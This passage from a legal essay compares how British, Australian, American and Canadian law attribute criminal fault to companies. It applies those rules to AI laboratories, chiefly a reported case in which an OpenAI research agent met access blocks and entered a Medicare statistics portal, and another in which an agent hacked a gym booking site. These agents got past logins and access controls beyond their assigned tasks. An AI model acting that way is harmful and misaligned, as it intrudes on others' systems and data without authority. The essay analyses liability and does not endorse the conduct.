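The Crime and Policing Act 2026 kept this definition and dropped the list. Section 250, in force since 29 June 2026, makes a company guilty of any offence under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. The law firm Dechert's briefing *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions computer misuse, data protection and health and safety among the areas now covered. The identification doctrine remains as an alternative, according to an article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary.

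To prove that a manager acted within the "scope of authority", prosecutors need only show that the act was of a type the manager could generally carry out, such as negotiating with investors. The company need not have authorised the crime or known about it. A case like Barclays would probably go differently today, because the chief executive would clearly be a senior manager and deceiving the board would no longer protect the bank. Section 250 also seems to allow the result that Davis found extraordinary, in which a company is guilty of a conspiracy that its own committee stopped. The Tesco result would probably be the same, since one store among hundreds is hardly a substantial part of the business.

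Taking reasonable precautions is no defence for a company (Hargreaves 2026, *Section 250*). In this respect British law has moved closer to the American rule, though it still requires the guilty person to be much more senior.

### Who signs off at a laboratory

Section 250 could not apply to the Medicare incident, which happened eleven days before it came into force and apparently had no connection with Britain. But it might well cover an American laboratory whose agent entered a British health agency's portal in the same way now. The Act covers companies incorporated abroad. If all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom, the company would be liable only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. The main British hacking statute, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, can apply to someone abroad when the target computer is in Britain.

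A prosecutor would first look for a senior manager. Laboratories often require a few named people to approve a large training run, an agent's access to the internet or the release of a model. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions, not on job title. The head of agent research would probably qualify, and an engineer who changed a network setting on instructions would not. Signed approvals help by showing who made a decision that might otherwise be hard to trace because many people were involved. A release committee would also protect the company less than the Barclays committees did, because its members may be senior managers.

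It is harder to prove that the person who signed committed an offence. The basic offence in the 1990 Act requires that the person intended to gain access to data and knew the access was unauthorised. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a broader offence of knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. That offence would not have covered the Medicare statistics, but it could cover patient records. The table shows how a case might depend on what the head of research knew.

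| What the head of research knew | Unauthorised access | Obtaining personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about agents getting past blocks | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Agents had got past login pages in earlier runs, but approved internet access anyway | Probably not guilty, because seeing a risk is not intending the result | Possibly guilty, if taking the risk was unreasonable |
| An agent was inside the portal, but let it continue | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |

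Even in the second and third rows, a court would have to accept that the manager's decision amounted to doing what the agent did. It would accept this more readily of a manager who watched the intrusion and could have stopped it than of one who signed a form weeks earlier. British law also has no equivalent of the instruction in the Bank of New England case, so a court applying section 250 would not combine what several managers each knew to make one guilty person.

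### What senior managers are better off not knowing

Under the American rule, a laboratory that wants to avoid liability has to keep its whole staff ignorant, for example by not testing. Section 250 makes it useful to keep only senior managers ignorant. Researchers can test as much as they like and know exactly how their agents misbehave, provided that nobody tells a senior manager. A form with only the words "risks reviewed and acceptable" would show who approved the run but very little about what they knew.

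The incentive to avoid knowing has limits. English courts treat a person who deliberately shuts their eyes to the obvious as knowing it, so a head of research who told staff not to send bad news would be taking a serious risk. Knowledge also matters mainly when the manager goes ahead anyway. A manager who hears that an agent is inside a government system and stops it is unlikely to trigger liability under section 250. The same is true of one who learns of an intrusion after it has ended, because a guilty mind must accompany the act. OpenAI's review of its old records would not by itself have made anyone guilty of the June access.

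A manager who has read such a review and then approves the same network settings can no longer say that the risk was unknown. If an offence requires only recklessness, this gives a cautious company a reason to fix the settings, but it gives a cynical one a reason to keep the review from the manager. The manager may resist this, since they could be prosecuted too. Good evidence that the risk is small is a strong answer to an accusation of recklessness, so a careful manager has some reason to demand it before approving anything.

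Tesco avoided its £25 fine because it could show courses, manuals and weekly inspections, but section 250 gives a company no direct credit for such care. A laboratory with excellent testing is still guilty if one senior manager commits an offence at work. If a laboratory's senior managers honestly did not know what their agents were doing, it is not guilty, even if it did no testing.

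## How does Australian law find fault in a company's culture?

Under Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, a court can treat a company as having acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly because of the attitudes and practices among its staff, even if its directors knew nothing about the offence. The American and British rules differ on how senior the guilty person must be, but both require a court to find that person first, and how well the company managed its staff hardly affects the verdict under either.

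### Where the idea came from

The American philosopher Peter French argued from the late 1970s that a company can be responsible for its actions in its own right. On this view, a responsible agent must act for reasons. Quaid explains in *The Assessment of Corporate Criminal Liability on the Basis of Corporate Identity* that a company must therefore have corporate reasons for an act, whatever reasons the people involved had. French located these reasons in the company's internal decision structure, meaning its chain of command and the policies that determine which decisions count as the company's. Suppose three directors of an airline vote to buy a rival. One wants a promotion, another owns shares in the rival and the third wants to end the debate. The airline's reason may still be its policy of expanding into Asia, even though no director voted for that reason.

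Some lawyers liked this conclusion but not the moral language. Brent Fisse, an Australian criminal lawyer whom Quaid quotes, wrote in 1983 that companies "lack a conscience in any real sense", so their guilt could not depend on sin. He proposed judging a company partly by how it reacted after causing harm, so that it would be at fault for failing to correct its procedures. In 1988 Fisse and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a theory built only on individuals cannot "account for the corporateness of corporate action".

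Pamela Bucy, an American law professor, turned the idea into something a prosecutor could prove. In a 1991 article, *Corporate Ethos*, Bucy argued that a company should be guilty only if its ethos encouraged the offence. Jurors would look at the company's goals, training and monitoring, how it paid people and how it had dealt with earlier offences. Bucy intended this partly to narrow the American rule.

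Australia used the same idea to widen liability. In 1993, a committee of government lawyers drafting a model criminal code criticised the Tesco decision, which had let a supermarket chain avoid liability for its store manager's carelessness, as "unrealistically narrow". The committee thought it fair to hold companies liable for "policies and practices adopted as their method of operation". Parliament enacted the committee's scheme as Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code Act 1995, which has applied to federal offences committed since 15 December 2001, unless another statute excludes it.

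### Whose acts and whose state of mind

Under section 12.1, which opens Part 2.5, the Code applies to companies as it does to individuals, with any necessary changes. A company can be guilty of any offence, including one punishable by imprisonment.

Under section 12.2, if an employee, agent or officer commits a physical element of an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their job or authority, the company commits it too. The federal Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12*, part of a guide for practitioners, explains that a company can rarely do anything except through "the medium of a human agent". The section therefore doesn't easily cover a harmful act by a machine. Different people can supply different physical elements of the same offence, but several people's conduct probably can't be combined to make up a single element, according to the Australian Law Reform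 Commission's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020), a review of the whole scheme for the federal government.

Section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness. The company has the required state of mind if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* reproduces the section, which lists four ways to prove this:

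- the board of directors committed the conduct with the required state of mind, or authorised or permitted the offence;
- a high managerial agent did so;
- the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the relevant provision";
- the company failed to create and maintain a corporate culture that required compliance with that provision.

A high managerial agent is an employee, agent or officer whose duties carry so much responsibility that their conduct "may fairly be assumed to represent the body corporate's policy". The Australian Law Reform Commission found this definition hard to apply, because the Code does not specify who has to make the assumption, or which policy matters when a company has dozens.

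The attitude, policy, rule or practice that makes up a corporate culture can exist throughout a company or just in the part where the relevant activities take place, so a prosecutor could rely on one department's habit.

The Code gives a non-exhaustive list of two factors for the cultural routes. The first is whether a high managerial agent had previously authorised the same or a similar offence. The second is whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed or expected that a high managerial agent would have authorised it. This second factor concerns what ordinary staff understood, which may be very different from the compliance manual. The drafting committee gave the example of a factory whose workers know that they will lose their jobs unless they meet production targets, and that they can meet them only by taking the safety guards off the machines. The company has tacitly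 authorised them to break the law, even though nobody ordered it.

If prosecutors rely on a high managerial agent, the company avoids liability by proving that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. The cultural routes have no such defence. The drafters did not explain the difference, but it makes sense, since a company that took care to prevent an offence is unlikely to have had a culture that tolerated it.

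### Negligence without a negligent person

Section 12.4 sets a separate, broader rule for negligence. The test is the same as for an individual, but if no single employee was negligent enough to meet it, a court may look at the company's conduct "as a whole" and add together what any number of its staff did. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* describes this as explicit recognition of collective blame. It takes the standard of care to be that of a reasonable company, which may be higher than any one employee could meet.

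Under section 12.4, a court may also infer negligence if the offence was substantially due to inadequate management, control or supervision of staff, or to a failure to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the people who needed it. The section allows a court to combine what employees failed to do, whereas the First Circuit allowed a jury to combine what employees knew in the American bank case.

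Sections 12.5 and 12.6 concern offences that need no fault element. When an employee made a reasonable mistake about the facts, the company has a defence only if it also proves that it exercised due diligence. The company cannot treat an unexpected act by its own staff as an outside event beyond its control.

### The prawn exporter

An invented example shows how the routes diverge. A company exports frozen prawns, and a clerk must sign a certificate giving the temperature of each load. It is an offence to sign a certificate knowing that it is false. The company might come before a court in any of these situations:

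- **Board order:** the directors agree that staff will certify every load at minus 18 degrees, whatever the gauge shows.
- **Manager's order:** the head of exports gives that instruction without telling the board.
- **Dock habit:** nobody gives an instruction, but clerks have written "minus 18" for years and teach newcomers to do it. The supervisor sends home anyone who delays a lorry to check. One clerk signs for a load that is obviously thawing.
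- **No training:** there is no such habit, but the company has never trained its clerks or checked a certificate. One of them signs for a thawing load to get it out on time.
- **Rogue clerk:** the company trains its clerks, audits certificates and has dismissed people for falsifying them. A clerk signs for a thawing load anyway, also to get it out on time.
- **Broken gauge:** the maintenance team knows that the gauge sticks, but has no way of telling the dock. A clerk signs a false certificate in good faith.

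The table compares the likely results under Part 2.5, the American rule and section 250 of the British Act of 2026, if each applied to the offence.

| Situation | Australia | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board order | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Manager's order | Guilty, unless the company proves due diligence | Guilty | Probably guilty |
| Dock habit | Guilty through its culture | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
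| No training | Possibly guilty, for lacking a culture of compliance | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Rogue clerk | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Broken gauge | Disputed | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

Two companies each have a junior clerk who knowingly signs a false certificate, but only the first company had let lying become normal. The second company's clerk was a rogue. American law convicts both companies, and British law probably convicts neither. Part 2.5 of the Australian Criminal Code convicts only the first.

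If the warm prawns made people ill, prosecutors might also charge the company with negligently exporting unsafe food. They could then use section 12.4 to argue negligence over the broken gauge, because the company had no system for passing a necessary warning to the dock. A court could find the company negligent if that lapse was gross and the danger high, even if no clerk or mechanic did anything very bad.

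### Must an employee have had a guilty mind?

The broken gauge is disputed because lawyers disagree about whether the cultural routes need a guilty individual. The Attorney-General's Department thinks they do. Under section 12.3, the company must have authorised or permitted "the commission of the offence", and if nobody had the required state of mind, nobody committed an offence that the company could have authorised. The Code's second factor also refers to the employee who committed the offence.

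The department supports this with the example of a construction company that neglects safety and whose crane driver kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter by negligence. But if a careless culture could also count as an intention to kill, the same facts would make the company guilty of murder. The department concludes that only the driver's state of mind can separate the two crimes.

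Eric Colvin, an academic lawyer, instead reads the section as allowing fault to lie in the company's culture "even though it is not present in any individual". The commentators Jonathan Clough and Carmel Mulhern think it would be "a backward step" to make a company's guilt depend on an individual's, since the scheme was meant to avoid that.

The department's reading is closer to the wording, but Colvin's better serves the purpose. The crane example is less of a problem for Colvin than it looks, because a court can ask exactly what the culture encouraged. A site where crews routinely swing loads over people's heads and joke about the near misses has a culture of taking a known risk, which resembles recklessness. A site with out-of-date manuals is only careless, and neither site has a culture of killing people on purpose. The Australian Law Reform Commission takes the similar view that the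 authorisation or permission must itself amount to intention, knowledge or recklessness, depending on the offence.

Knowledge is harder to attribute to a company's culture than recklessness. Nobody who knew about the gauge had seen the certificate, so it is strange to claim that the prawn exporter knew its certificate was false. Calling the company reckless is less strange if it had a settled practice of ignoring reports of faulty equipment. No court has settled whether culture can supply either state of mind, and the answer determines whether the cultural routes can apply when a company's staff meant no harm and expected none.

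### One known case

By 2020, nearly two decades after Part 2.5 came into force, the Australian Law Reform Commission knew of only one case in which a court had considered the corporate-culture provisions. In 2015, prosecutors in Tasmania charged Mures Fishing over an alleged attempt to dishonestly influence a federal official. They argued that the company had failed to create a culture that required compliance with the law against this. Chief Justice Blow directed the jury to acquit because section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness but does not mention dishonesty.

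The Attorney-General's Department had foreseen this problem and thought section 12.3 should still apply, because the Code defines acting dishonestly as knowing that one's conduct is dishonest by ordinary standards, which makes knowledge part of dishonesty. Blow ruled the other way. He also found it "curious" that a single rule or policy could meet the Code's definition of corporate culture. Robert French, a federal judge who later became Chief Justice of Australia, had already called that definition "extraordinarily wide and vague".

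Federal prosecutors charged few companies with offences of any kind. Between mid-2009 and mid-2019, the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who handles most serious federal cases, began 580 prosecutions against companies and 28,361 against individuals. That is about one company prosecuted for every 49 people, while Australia has roughly one registered company for every nine inhabitants. The comparison is crude because many registered companies do very little. The Federal Court, which has only a small criminal jurisdiction, received four prosecutions of companies in that decade. Most of the companies charged were small, and most of the offences were regulatory. Prosecutors often dropped these cases, but usually won those they pursued to the end.

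Parliament has also excluded Part 2.5 from most of the 25 statutes that the Australian Law Reform Commission examined, including the main competition statute and the financial services chapter of the Corporations Act. These statutes generally rely on an older rule, copied from the Trade Practices Act 1974, under which the state of mind of any director, employee or agent acting within their authority counts as the company's. Only about half of the versions of this rule include a defence for companies that took precautions. Part 2.5 still applies to the Code's own offences, including unauthorised access to computers.

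### The plan to drop the cultural routes

In November 2019 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed in a discussion paper that one rule for all federal offences and civil penalties replace the Code's ways of attributing fault to companies. A company would be responsible for the conduct and state of mind of its "associates", meaning anyone who performed services for it, unless it proved due diligence. One reason was that the concept of corporate culture was uncertain and did not seem to have helped prosecutors.

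Gans's *Submission* (2019), from a criminal law professor at the University of Melbourne, rejected that reasoning as "just supposition". Jeremy Gans accepted that prosecutors had not used the culture provisions. But Parliament had excluded them from about two-thirds of the statutes under review, so their disuse was no evidence that they would fail if they applied. He also objected to the proposed replacement on several grounds:

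- The definition of an associate would include plumbers, lawyers and advertisers, and the draft rule seemed to cover offences they committed at home or on holiday.
- A company would have to prove its own innocence. The discussion paper defended this on the ground that companies are better placed to give evidence of their precautions. Gans replied that the state can force a company to hand over documents, that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, and that they lose records and experienced staff.
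- One rule cannot suit every offence. Gans wanted Part 2.5 to remain the default, with two stricter alternatives that Parliament could choose for particular offences. Both would make a company answer for its associates, one with a due diligence defence and the other without.

Disuse proves little against the provisions, as Gans argues, or in their favour. Part 2.5 applied to hundreds of offences in the Code itself, yet prosecutors hardly tried the cultural routes. The best evidence for keeping them came from the Director of Public Prosecutions, who told the inquiry that some cases then under way relied on corporate culture, and saw no sound basis for abandoning an idea that nobody had properly tested. Elise Bant, a law professor known for the theory that a company's systems reveal its state of mind, warned that the other attribution rules may encourage companies to disperse knowledge and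 responsibility.

### Two options in the final report

In its final report of April 2020, the Australian Law Reform Commission dropped the word "associate" from its earlier proposal and left the government to choose between two ways of rewriting section 12.3.

| | Section 12.3 now | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose fault counts | The board or a high managerial agent | The board, or any officer, employee or agent acting within their authority | Any officer, employee or agent acting within their authority |
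| A culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence | Proves fault | Proves fault | No longer proves fault |
| Failure to maintain a culture of compliance | Proves fault | No longer proves fault | No longer proves fault |
| Defence | Due diligence, if prosecutors rely on a manager | Reasonable precautions, if they rely on an individual | Reasonable precautions |

Option 1 would keep and strengthen the route based on a bad culture. It would replace "commission of the offence" with "relevant physical element", so that prosecutors would no longer have to find an individual who had committed the whole offence. In effect, this would adopt Colvin's reading. The definition would refer to attitudes, policies and rules in the plural, which would address Chief Justice Blow's complaint that one rule is not a culture.

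The Australian Law Reform Commission would remove the other cultural route because it thought it wrong to make prosecutors prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that a company lacked a culture requiring compliance. This objection seems overstated. Prosecutors often prove failures to act, and a company's failure to train or check its clerks leaves plenty of evidence. The main weakness of this route is that the Code does not specify how much a company must do before its culture "requires" compliance.

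Option 2 is close to the American rule with a defence added. Company culture would matter only when a company used that defence and tried to show that its precautions were real. The prawn exporter would be convicted on the basis of the dock clerk's knowledge, since it could hardly claim to have taken precautions against its own habit. The company with the rogue clerk would probably go free. The company with the broken gauge could not be convicted of knowingly giving a false certificate, because Option 2 still requires one person to have had the guilty mind. Under Option 1, a court could still look for fault in how the company worked.

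A defence of reasonable precautions would also change the incentives that Arlen identified in American law, because a company's testing and monitoring would count in its favour. Gans's complaint about the burden of proof applies to both options, but more strongly to Option 2, where a company's main protection, once an employee's guilt was clear, would be to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

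Neither option appears to have become law, and Part 2.5 seems unchanged since Parliament passed it. In 2024 Parliament instead passed a narrower measure, an offence of failing to prevent the bribery of foreign officials.

### Why Canada chose senior officers

Canada's government considered the Australian model when it was new. An explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia had killed 26 men in 1992, and a parliamentary committee heard evidence on how the law should treat companies after such disasters. Trade unions and victims' groups generally supported a test based on corporate culture, but the government did not. The Department of Justice Canada's *Government Response to the Fifteenth Report of the Standing Committee* (2002) gives its reasons. Nobody had tested the model in a prosecution for death or injury. It would not make investigations simpler, since finding out whether directors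 tolerated lax procedures takes much the same work as finding out whether they ordered them. Above all, the government considered culture "too vague to constitute the necessary corporate mens rea".

The government also rejected the American rule because it thought a company should not be marked as a criminal when it was not morally to blame. But it accepted that existing Canadian law, a version of the identification doctrine, let large companies use complicated decision-making to avoid liability.

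The compromise, which became law in 2003, was to look at senior officers, the people who play an important role in setting an organisation's policies or who manage an important part of its activities. An organisation is guilty of an offence that requires intention or knowledge if a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit it, commits the offence, directs other staff to do the forbidden act, or knows that someone in the organisation is committing an offence and fails to take all reasonable steps to stop it. For negligence, a court can combine the conduct of several staff, but it must also find that the senior officers responsible fell well short of reasonable care.

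Canadian judges have read "senior officer" broadly. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission, they understand Parliament to have extended liability from the boardroom to the plant floor. In a case against the construction company Metron, the senior officer was a site supervisor hired by a project manager. The Canadian test can therefore cover people well below the level of the British senior manager, but it still requires an individual to be at fault.

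England and Wales also did not adopt a corporate-culture rule like Australia's. The Law Commission left such a rule out of the reform options in its 2022 paper, and Parliament adopted the senior-manager test.

The objection that culture is too vague has weakened since 2002, because Australian judges now regularly assess it when they sentence companies or set civil penalties. In two cases against Japanese shipping companies, decided in 2017 and 2019, Justice Wigney found that illegal cartel dealings appeared to be part of the culture in the relevant part of each business. Senior managers knew about the dealings and took part, and staff took care to hide them. In a 2020 case against a financial advice company owned by AMP, Justice Lee called a culture of compliance "amorphous" but said a company does not acquire one merely by buying expensive systems. However, both shipping companies had pleaded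 guilty and the AMP case was about a civil penalty, so neither judge had to decide whether a company's culture proved its knowledge or intent.

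## Does corporate-culture liability fit a harm that no engineer chose?

On paper, Australia's rule suits harm from a trained model better than the American or British rule does. One person at a laboratory might reward agents for finishing tasks, another might leave the research environment connected to the internet, and a third might put off reading the logs. A jury would probably call none of them a criminal. But their habits may amount to a practice of running agents first and checking later, and Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code treats a practice as part of a company's culture. A prosecutor could present that practice to a jury without singling out a culprit, and would only have to show that it existed in the part of the company where the agents ran.

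Convicting the company may also be fairer. The Attorney-General's Department quotes Brent Fisse, the criminal lawyer whose work influenced the Code, as saying that where fault runs throughout an organisation, the law should rely on the company's liability "rather than prosecute a few scapegoats". In a laboratory, the scapegoat would probably be the engineer who started the run. A laboratory that checks its agents properly could also rely on those checks in its defence at trial, which it could not do under the American rule.

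These are good reasons to prefer the rule, but they all concern fault. A company must also have done what some offence forbids, with the state of mind that offence requires. The obvious offence is a poor match for the case of the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026.

### Unauthorised access to restricted data

The Parliament of Australia's *Cybercrime Act 2001* created the offence and put it in section 478.1 of the Code. In the current text of the Australian Government's *Criminal Code Act 1995*, a person commits it if the person:

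- causes unauthorised access to restricted data, or unauthorised modification of it;
- intends to cause that access or modification; and
- knows that it is unauthorised.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison, but the Attorney-General's Department notes that the Crimes Act 1914 lets a court fine a company instead. At the rates in force in June 2026, the maximum fine for one offence was about A$200,000, less than half of what OpenAI was spending each day by October to review its old records. Running the model outside Australia would probably not protect OpenAI, because the offence covers some conduct abroad and the data was on an Australian computer.

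Opinion quickly divided on whether anyone should bring such a charge. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, who thought Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and holding its officers accountable. He called OpenAI's security woeful and said it could have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, thought leaving the hack unchallenged would set "a poor social precedent", since more such attacks were likely.

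The lawyer in the same article, Blaine Hattie of Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, was much more doubtful. Hattie could not say whether anyone had committed an offence but gave section 478.1 as a relevant example, and called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expected to be very difficult. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* lists section 478.1 among the laws that could apply when an AI system's break-in has an Australian link, but an offence that applies can still be nearly impossible to prove.

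Walsh and McKay were talking about who deserves blame and Hattie about what a prosecutor can prove, so all of them may be right.

### Was the data restricted?

For this offence, data is restricted if it is held in a computer and an access control system limits access to it. Rex Patrick, a former Australian senator, writes in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* (2026) that the agent met blocks that stopped it getting some information, and responded by gaining unauthorised access to the portal. That account would satisfy the definition. But archived copies of the portal's code, reported in September, seemed to send visitors to an entry point with no login. If the agent only followed that path, OpenAI's lawyers would argue that no system controlled access to the files it reached.

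The definition does not require a strong control system, so the weakness that Services Australia found in its portal would not by itself defeat a charge. The offence may not cover a page that its owner meant to protect but forgot to. Investigators could probably settle the point from the agent's activity logs, which would show whether it was refused access, what it tried next and whether it used any of the credentials it retrieved.

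A second possible charge is modification, meaning that someone altered, removed or added data. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, reports that the agent gained high-level access that would let it write files to the server. That access made the incident more serious, but it does not by itself show that the agent modified any data.

### Who caused the access?

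Section 12.2 of the Code attributes to a company the acts of its employees, agents and officers. A model is probably none of these, because software has no legal personality, so the section probably does not attribute a model's acts to the company. No Australian court seems to have decided the point. The word "agent" is misleading here, since in law it means a person with authority to act for someone else. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney on the general point that "Only a legal person can be liable at law." He was commenting on an earlier Australian incident, in which a man asked an AI agent to book a gym class and it broke into the booking site.

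Even if no engineer chose the access, deploying the agent could well be the physical element of the offence, with the access as its result. Under the Code, a person causes unauthorised access if the person's conduct "substantially contributes to it", and the access can result indirectly from a computer's operation. An OpenAI employee started the run and others connected it to the live internet. Section 12.2 makes their conduct the company's own. According to *12.2 Physical elements*, from the Attorney-General's Department, the results of that conduct then count as results of what the company did.

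OpenAI might reply that its staff set a harmless research question and that the model's choice of route caused the harm. That argument can work when the choice was made by a human. If someone lends a friend a ladder and the friend uses it to burgle a house, courts usually treat the friend's free choice as the cause. The argument is much harder to make about a model, because the law does not recognise its output as a free choice. The company would have to blame its software as if it were a person while accepting that software cannot be guilty of a crime. No Australian court seems to have ruled on this either, but the prosecution has the better case.

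Prosecutors could also treat the company as having acted directly, without relying on an employee's conduct. The department notes that section 12.2 is not exhaustive and that courts sometimes take this approach. A company causes pollution if it lets a pollutant escape from its plant, and the prosecutor does not need to find the worker who left the valve open. The failure may even be that the company never gave anyone the job of preventing the escape. An agent that leaves its task and ends up inside someone else's server is quite like a leak. However, the comparison supports only the physical element, because many pollution offences require no guilty mind, while section 478.1 requires two kinds of guilty mind.

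Accomplice liability is less promising. According to Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk?*, the campaign group PauseAI wrote to the Attorney-General accusing OpenAI of recklessly "aiding" potential crime by releasing an earlier product. That theory could make sense if a human criminal had used the product, but an accomplice needs a principal offender, and in the Medicare case no person committed an offence that OpenAI could have aided.

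### Can a culture intend and know?

A commentary on the American legal news site Above the Law addresses the problem of fault by pointing to the models' purpose. It argues that OpenAI's models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems during the break-in, and that purpose is what matters under the American hacking statute. That may be true of the models, but the defendant would be OpenAI, whose staff had a different purpose.

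In the Australian case, staff wanted the agent to read public sources. They could still count as intending the access if they were aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor might try to show this awareness from the number of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 ends with an agent inside a system it should not have entered, and that a laboratory carries out 100,000 runs. The laboratory can expect about ten intrusions, and the chance of none is roughly one in 22,000. The prosecutor could then argue that staff who know the rate know that agents will break in somewhere.

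Courts are unlikely to accept this as intention. A car manufacturer knows that some of its cars will kill people this year, but nobody treats it as intending the deaths. The charge would also concern one particular portal, and in this example any given run had only a tiny chance of targeting it. Continuing the runs while knowing that some would cause intrusions may be reckless, or worse if the laboratory could easily have prevented them, but section 478.1 requires more than recklessness.

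The cultural routes in section 12.3 might fill the gap, but it is disputed whether they can do so when no individual had a guilty mind. On the Attorney-General's Department's reading, they cannot. The department gives the example of a company whose staff bribe foreign officials. If they do it to win business for the company, and the company tolerates it, both are guilty. If they do it only for private advantage, they lack the intention that the offence requires, so there is no offence for the company to have tolerated. OpenAI's staff are in a similar position, since nobody seems to have known that the agent was entering the portal. The department also takes "permitted" to mean giving permission, so merely failing to prevent something is not enough.

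On Eric Colvin's reading, the fault can lie in the culture itself. A prosecutor would still have to prove a culture that amounts to knowing that access is unauthorised, and unread logs are not evidence of that. It would be much better evidence if researchers had a settled understanding that login pages are just another obstacle and that an agent deserves full marks for getting past one. The practice itself would then involve entering systems the company had no right to enter. Nothing made public so far shows that OpenAI's researchers had such an understanding.

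The wording of section 12.3 gives prosecutors one more argument. A subsection prevents them from using the mere recklessness of a board or senior manager to prove intention or knowledge, but it does not mention the cultural routes. Read literally, the section could allow evidence of a culture that was careless about break-ins to prove that the company knew about this one. The department rejects this reading and infers a similar limit for culture, because otherwise the Code's distinction between intentional and reckless offences would disappear whenever the defendant was a company. The department is probably right, because it would be odd to convict a company of knowing something on evidence that would clear every individual in it, and a court would want clearer wording before doing so.

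### Haste and the relevant provision

Even if a court accepted Colvin's reading, the culture must still have directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with one particular provision, here section 478.1. The crane example in the department's guide illustrates this requirement, since a culture of neglecting safety is not a culture of breaking the law against murder.

Being careless in general is different from tolerating a specific offence. At one hypothetical laboratory, everyone is in a hurry. Staff launch runs late at night, skip reviews and close safety tickets unread, and one day an agent breaks into a government server. This laboratory has been careless about everything, including unauthorised access. At a second, staff have seen agents guess passwords on other people's websites, and they habitually note that the task succeeded and move on. This laboratory has tolerated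 the specific conduct that section 478.1 forbids.

A prosecutor of the first laboratory would rely on the words "led to". Directing, encouraging and tolerating all suggest some attitude to the breach, but haste can lead to a break-in even if nobody at the company has considered break-ins. Nobody has tested how broadly "led to" applies. If it means only that the culture was one of the causes, almost any badly run company would meet the test for almost any offence, and the cultural route would come close to punishing bad management. A court therefore has good reason to read the words narrowly.

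The other cultural route, failure to maintain a culture that required compliance, may suit laboratories better. A laboratory can have a strict code of conduct for its staff and train them on hacking law, but have no rule about what its agents may do when a website blocks them. If a company can cause unauthorised access by running software, a culture of compliance ought to cover the software too. This argument is new, and OpenAI would answer that a missing rule does not amount to authorising an offence.

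McKay's remark to Information Age that the models are "programmed to overcome obstacles" is relevant to both routes. It fairly describes how task-based training works, but most obstacles an agent meets are lawful to overcome, such as a dead link or a badly formatted table. The remark would help a prosecutor only alongside evidence that the training did nothing to teach agents to distinguish broken pages from locked ones, and that the people responsible were content with that.

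### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

Elise Bant's theory of systems intentionality is meant to address both the vagueness of culture and the lack of a guilty individual. On this theory, a company shows what it intends and knows through the systems of conduct, policies and practices it actually uses. A system is a set of connected steps for getting something done, a practice is a habit, and a policy is a more general statement of aims and values. A judge works out the company's state of mind from these, much as they would work out the meaning of a contract, without asking what anyone privately thought.

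The reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. A system exists to achieve something, so a company that adopts one intends the conduct it produces. If the company says that the conduct was an accident, it has to point to evidence, for example that someone switched the system on by mistake.
2. A company cannot run a system without knowing its main features.
3. If a system can realistically produce only one result, the company intends that result too.
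4. If a system will sooner or later cause serious harm and the company has left out any means of noticing and correcting it, the omission is part of the design. It may show that the company was reckless, or in a bad enough case that it intended the harm.

Suppose, for example, that a fund's software charges every account a monthly fee for financial advice unless the customer complains, and thousands of people pay for advice they never received. Perhaps no one at the fund decided to cheat them, but the fund chose to charge when in doubt and included no check on whether customers had received advice. Bant would treat those choices as revealing what the fund intended, regardless of who made them or what those people were thinking.

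Her answer to the complaint that culture is too vague to prove is that a court looks at settings, procedures and habits, which leave records. The theory then connects those facts to a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness.

The theory also limits when different people's knowledge can be added together. The Law Commission tested it with an example in which one manager knows that a debtor will default, another knows that the firm cannot survive without the money, and the chair, who knows neither, announces that the firm is sound. Bant would treat their combined knowledge as the company's only if those people were parts of one process. In a laboratory, one team may report that agents get past login pages while another team sets the network permissions. The company knows about the risk when it approves a run if the approval procedure includes reading that report, but not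 if the teams never deal with each other. This is more careful than the instruction in the Bank of New England case, which had no such limit.

The weak point in Bant's approach is deciding what the system is. OpenAI's system can be described broadly as one for answering research questions from public sources, in which case entering the portal was a malfunction. It can also be described narrowly as one for rewarding answers however the agent obtained them, and then entering the portal was the system working as designed. Both descriptions are accurate. Bant's approach replaces the vagueness of the word "culture" with uncertainty about which description to use. This is progress because lawyers can argue about that choice with evidence, but some vagueness remains.

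### A college that dropped its checks

In the civil case *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), Australia's highest court judged a company by the system it ran. The company was a vocational college trading as Captain Cook College. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid the college for each student still enrolled on a set date, and the student then owed the government the money. The college recruited through agents on commission, who therefore had a reason to sign up people who were unsuitable or did not understand what they were agreeing to.

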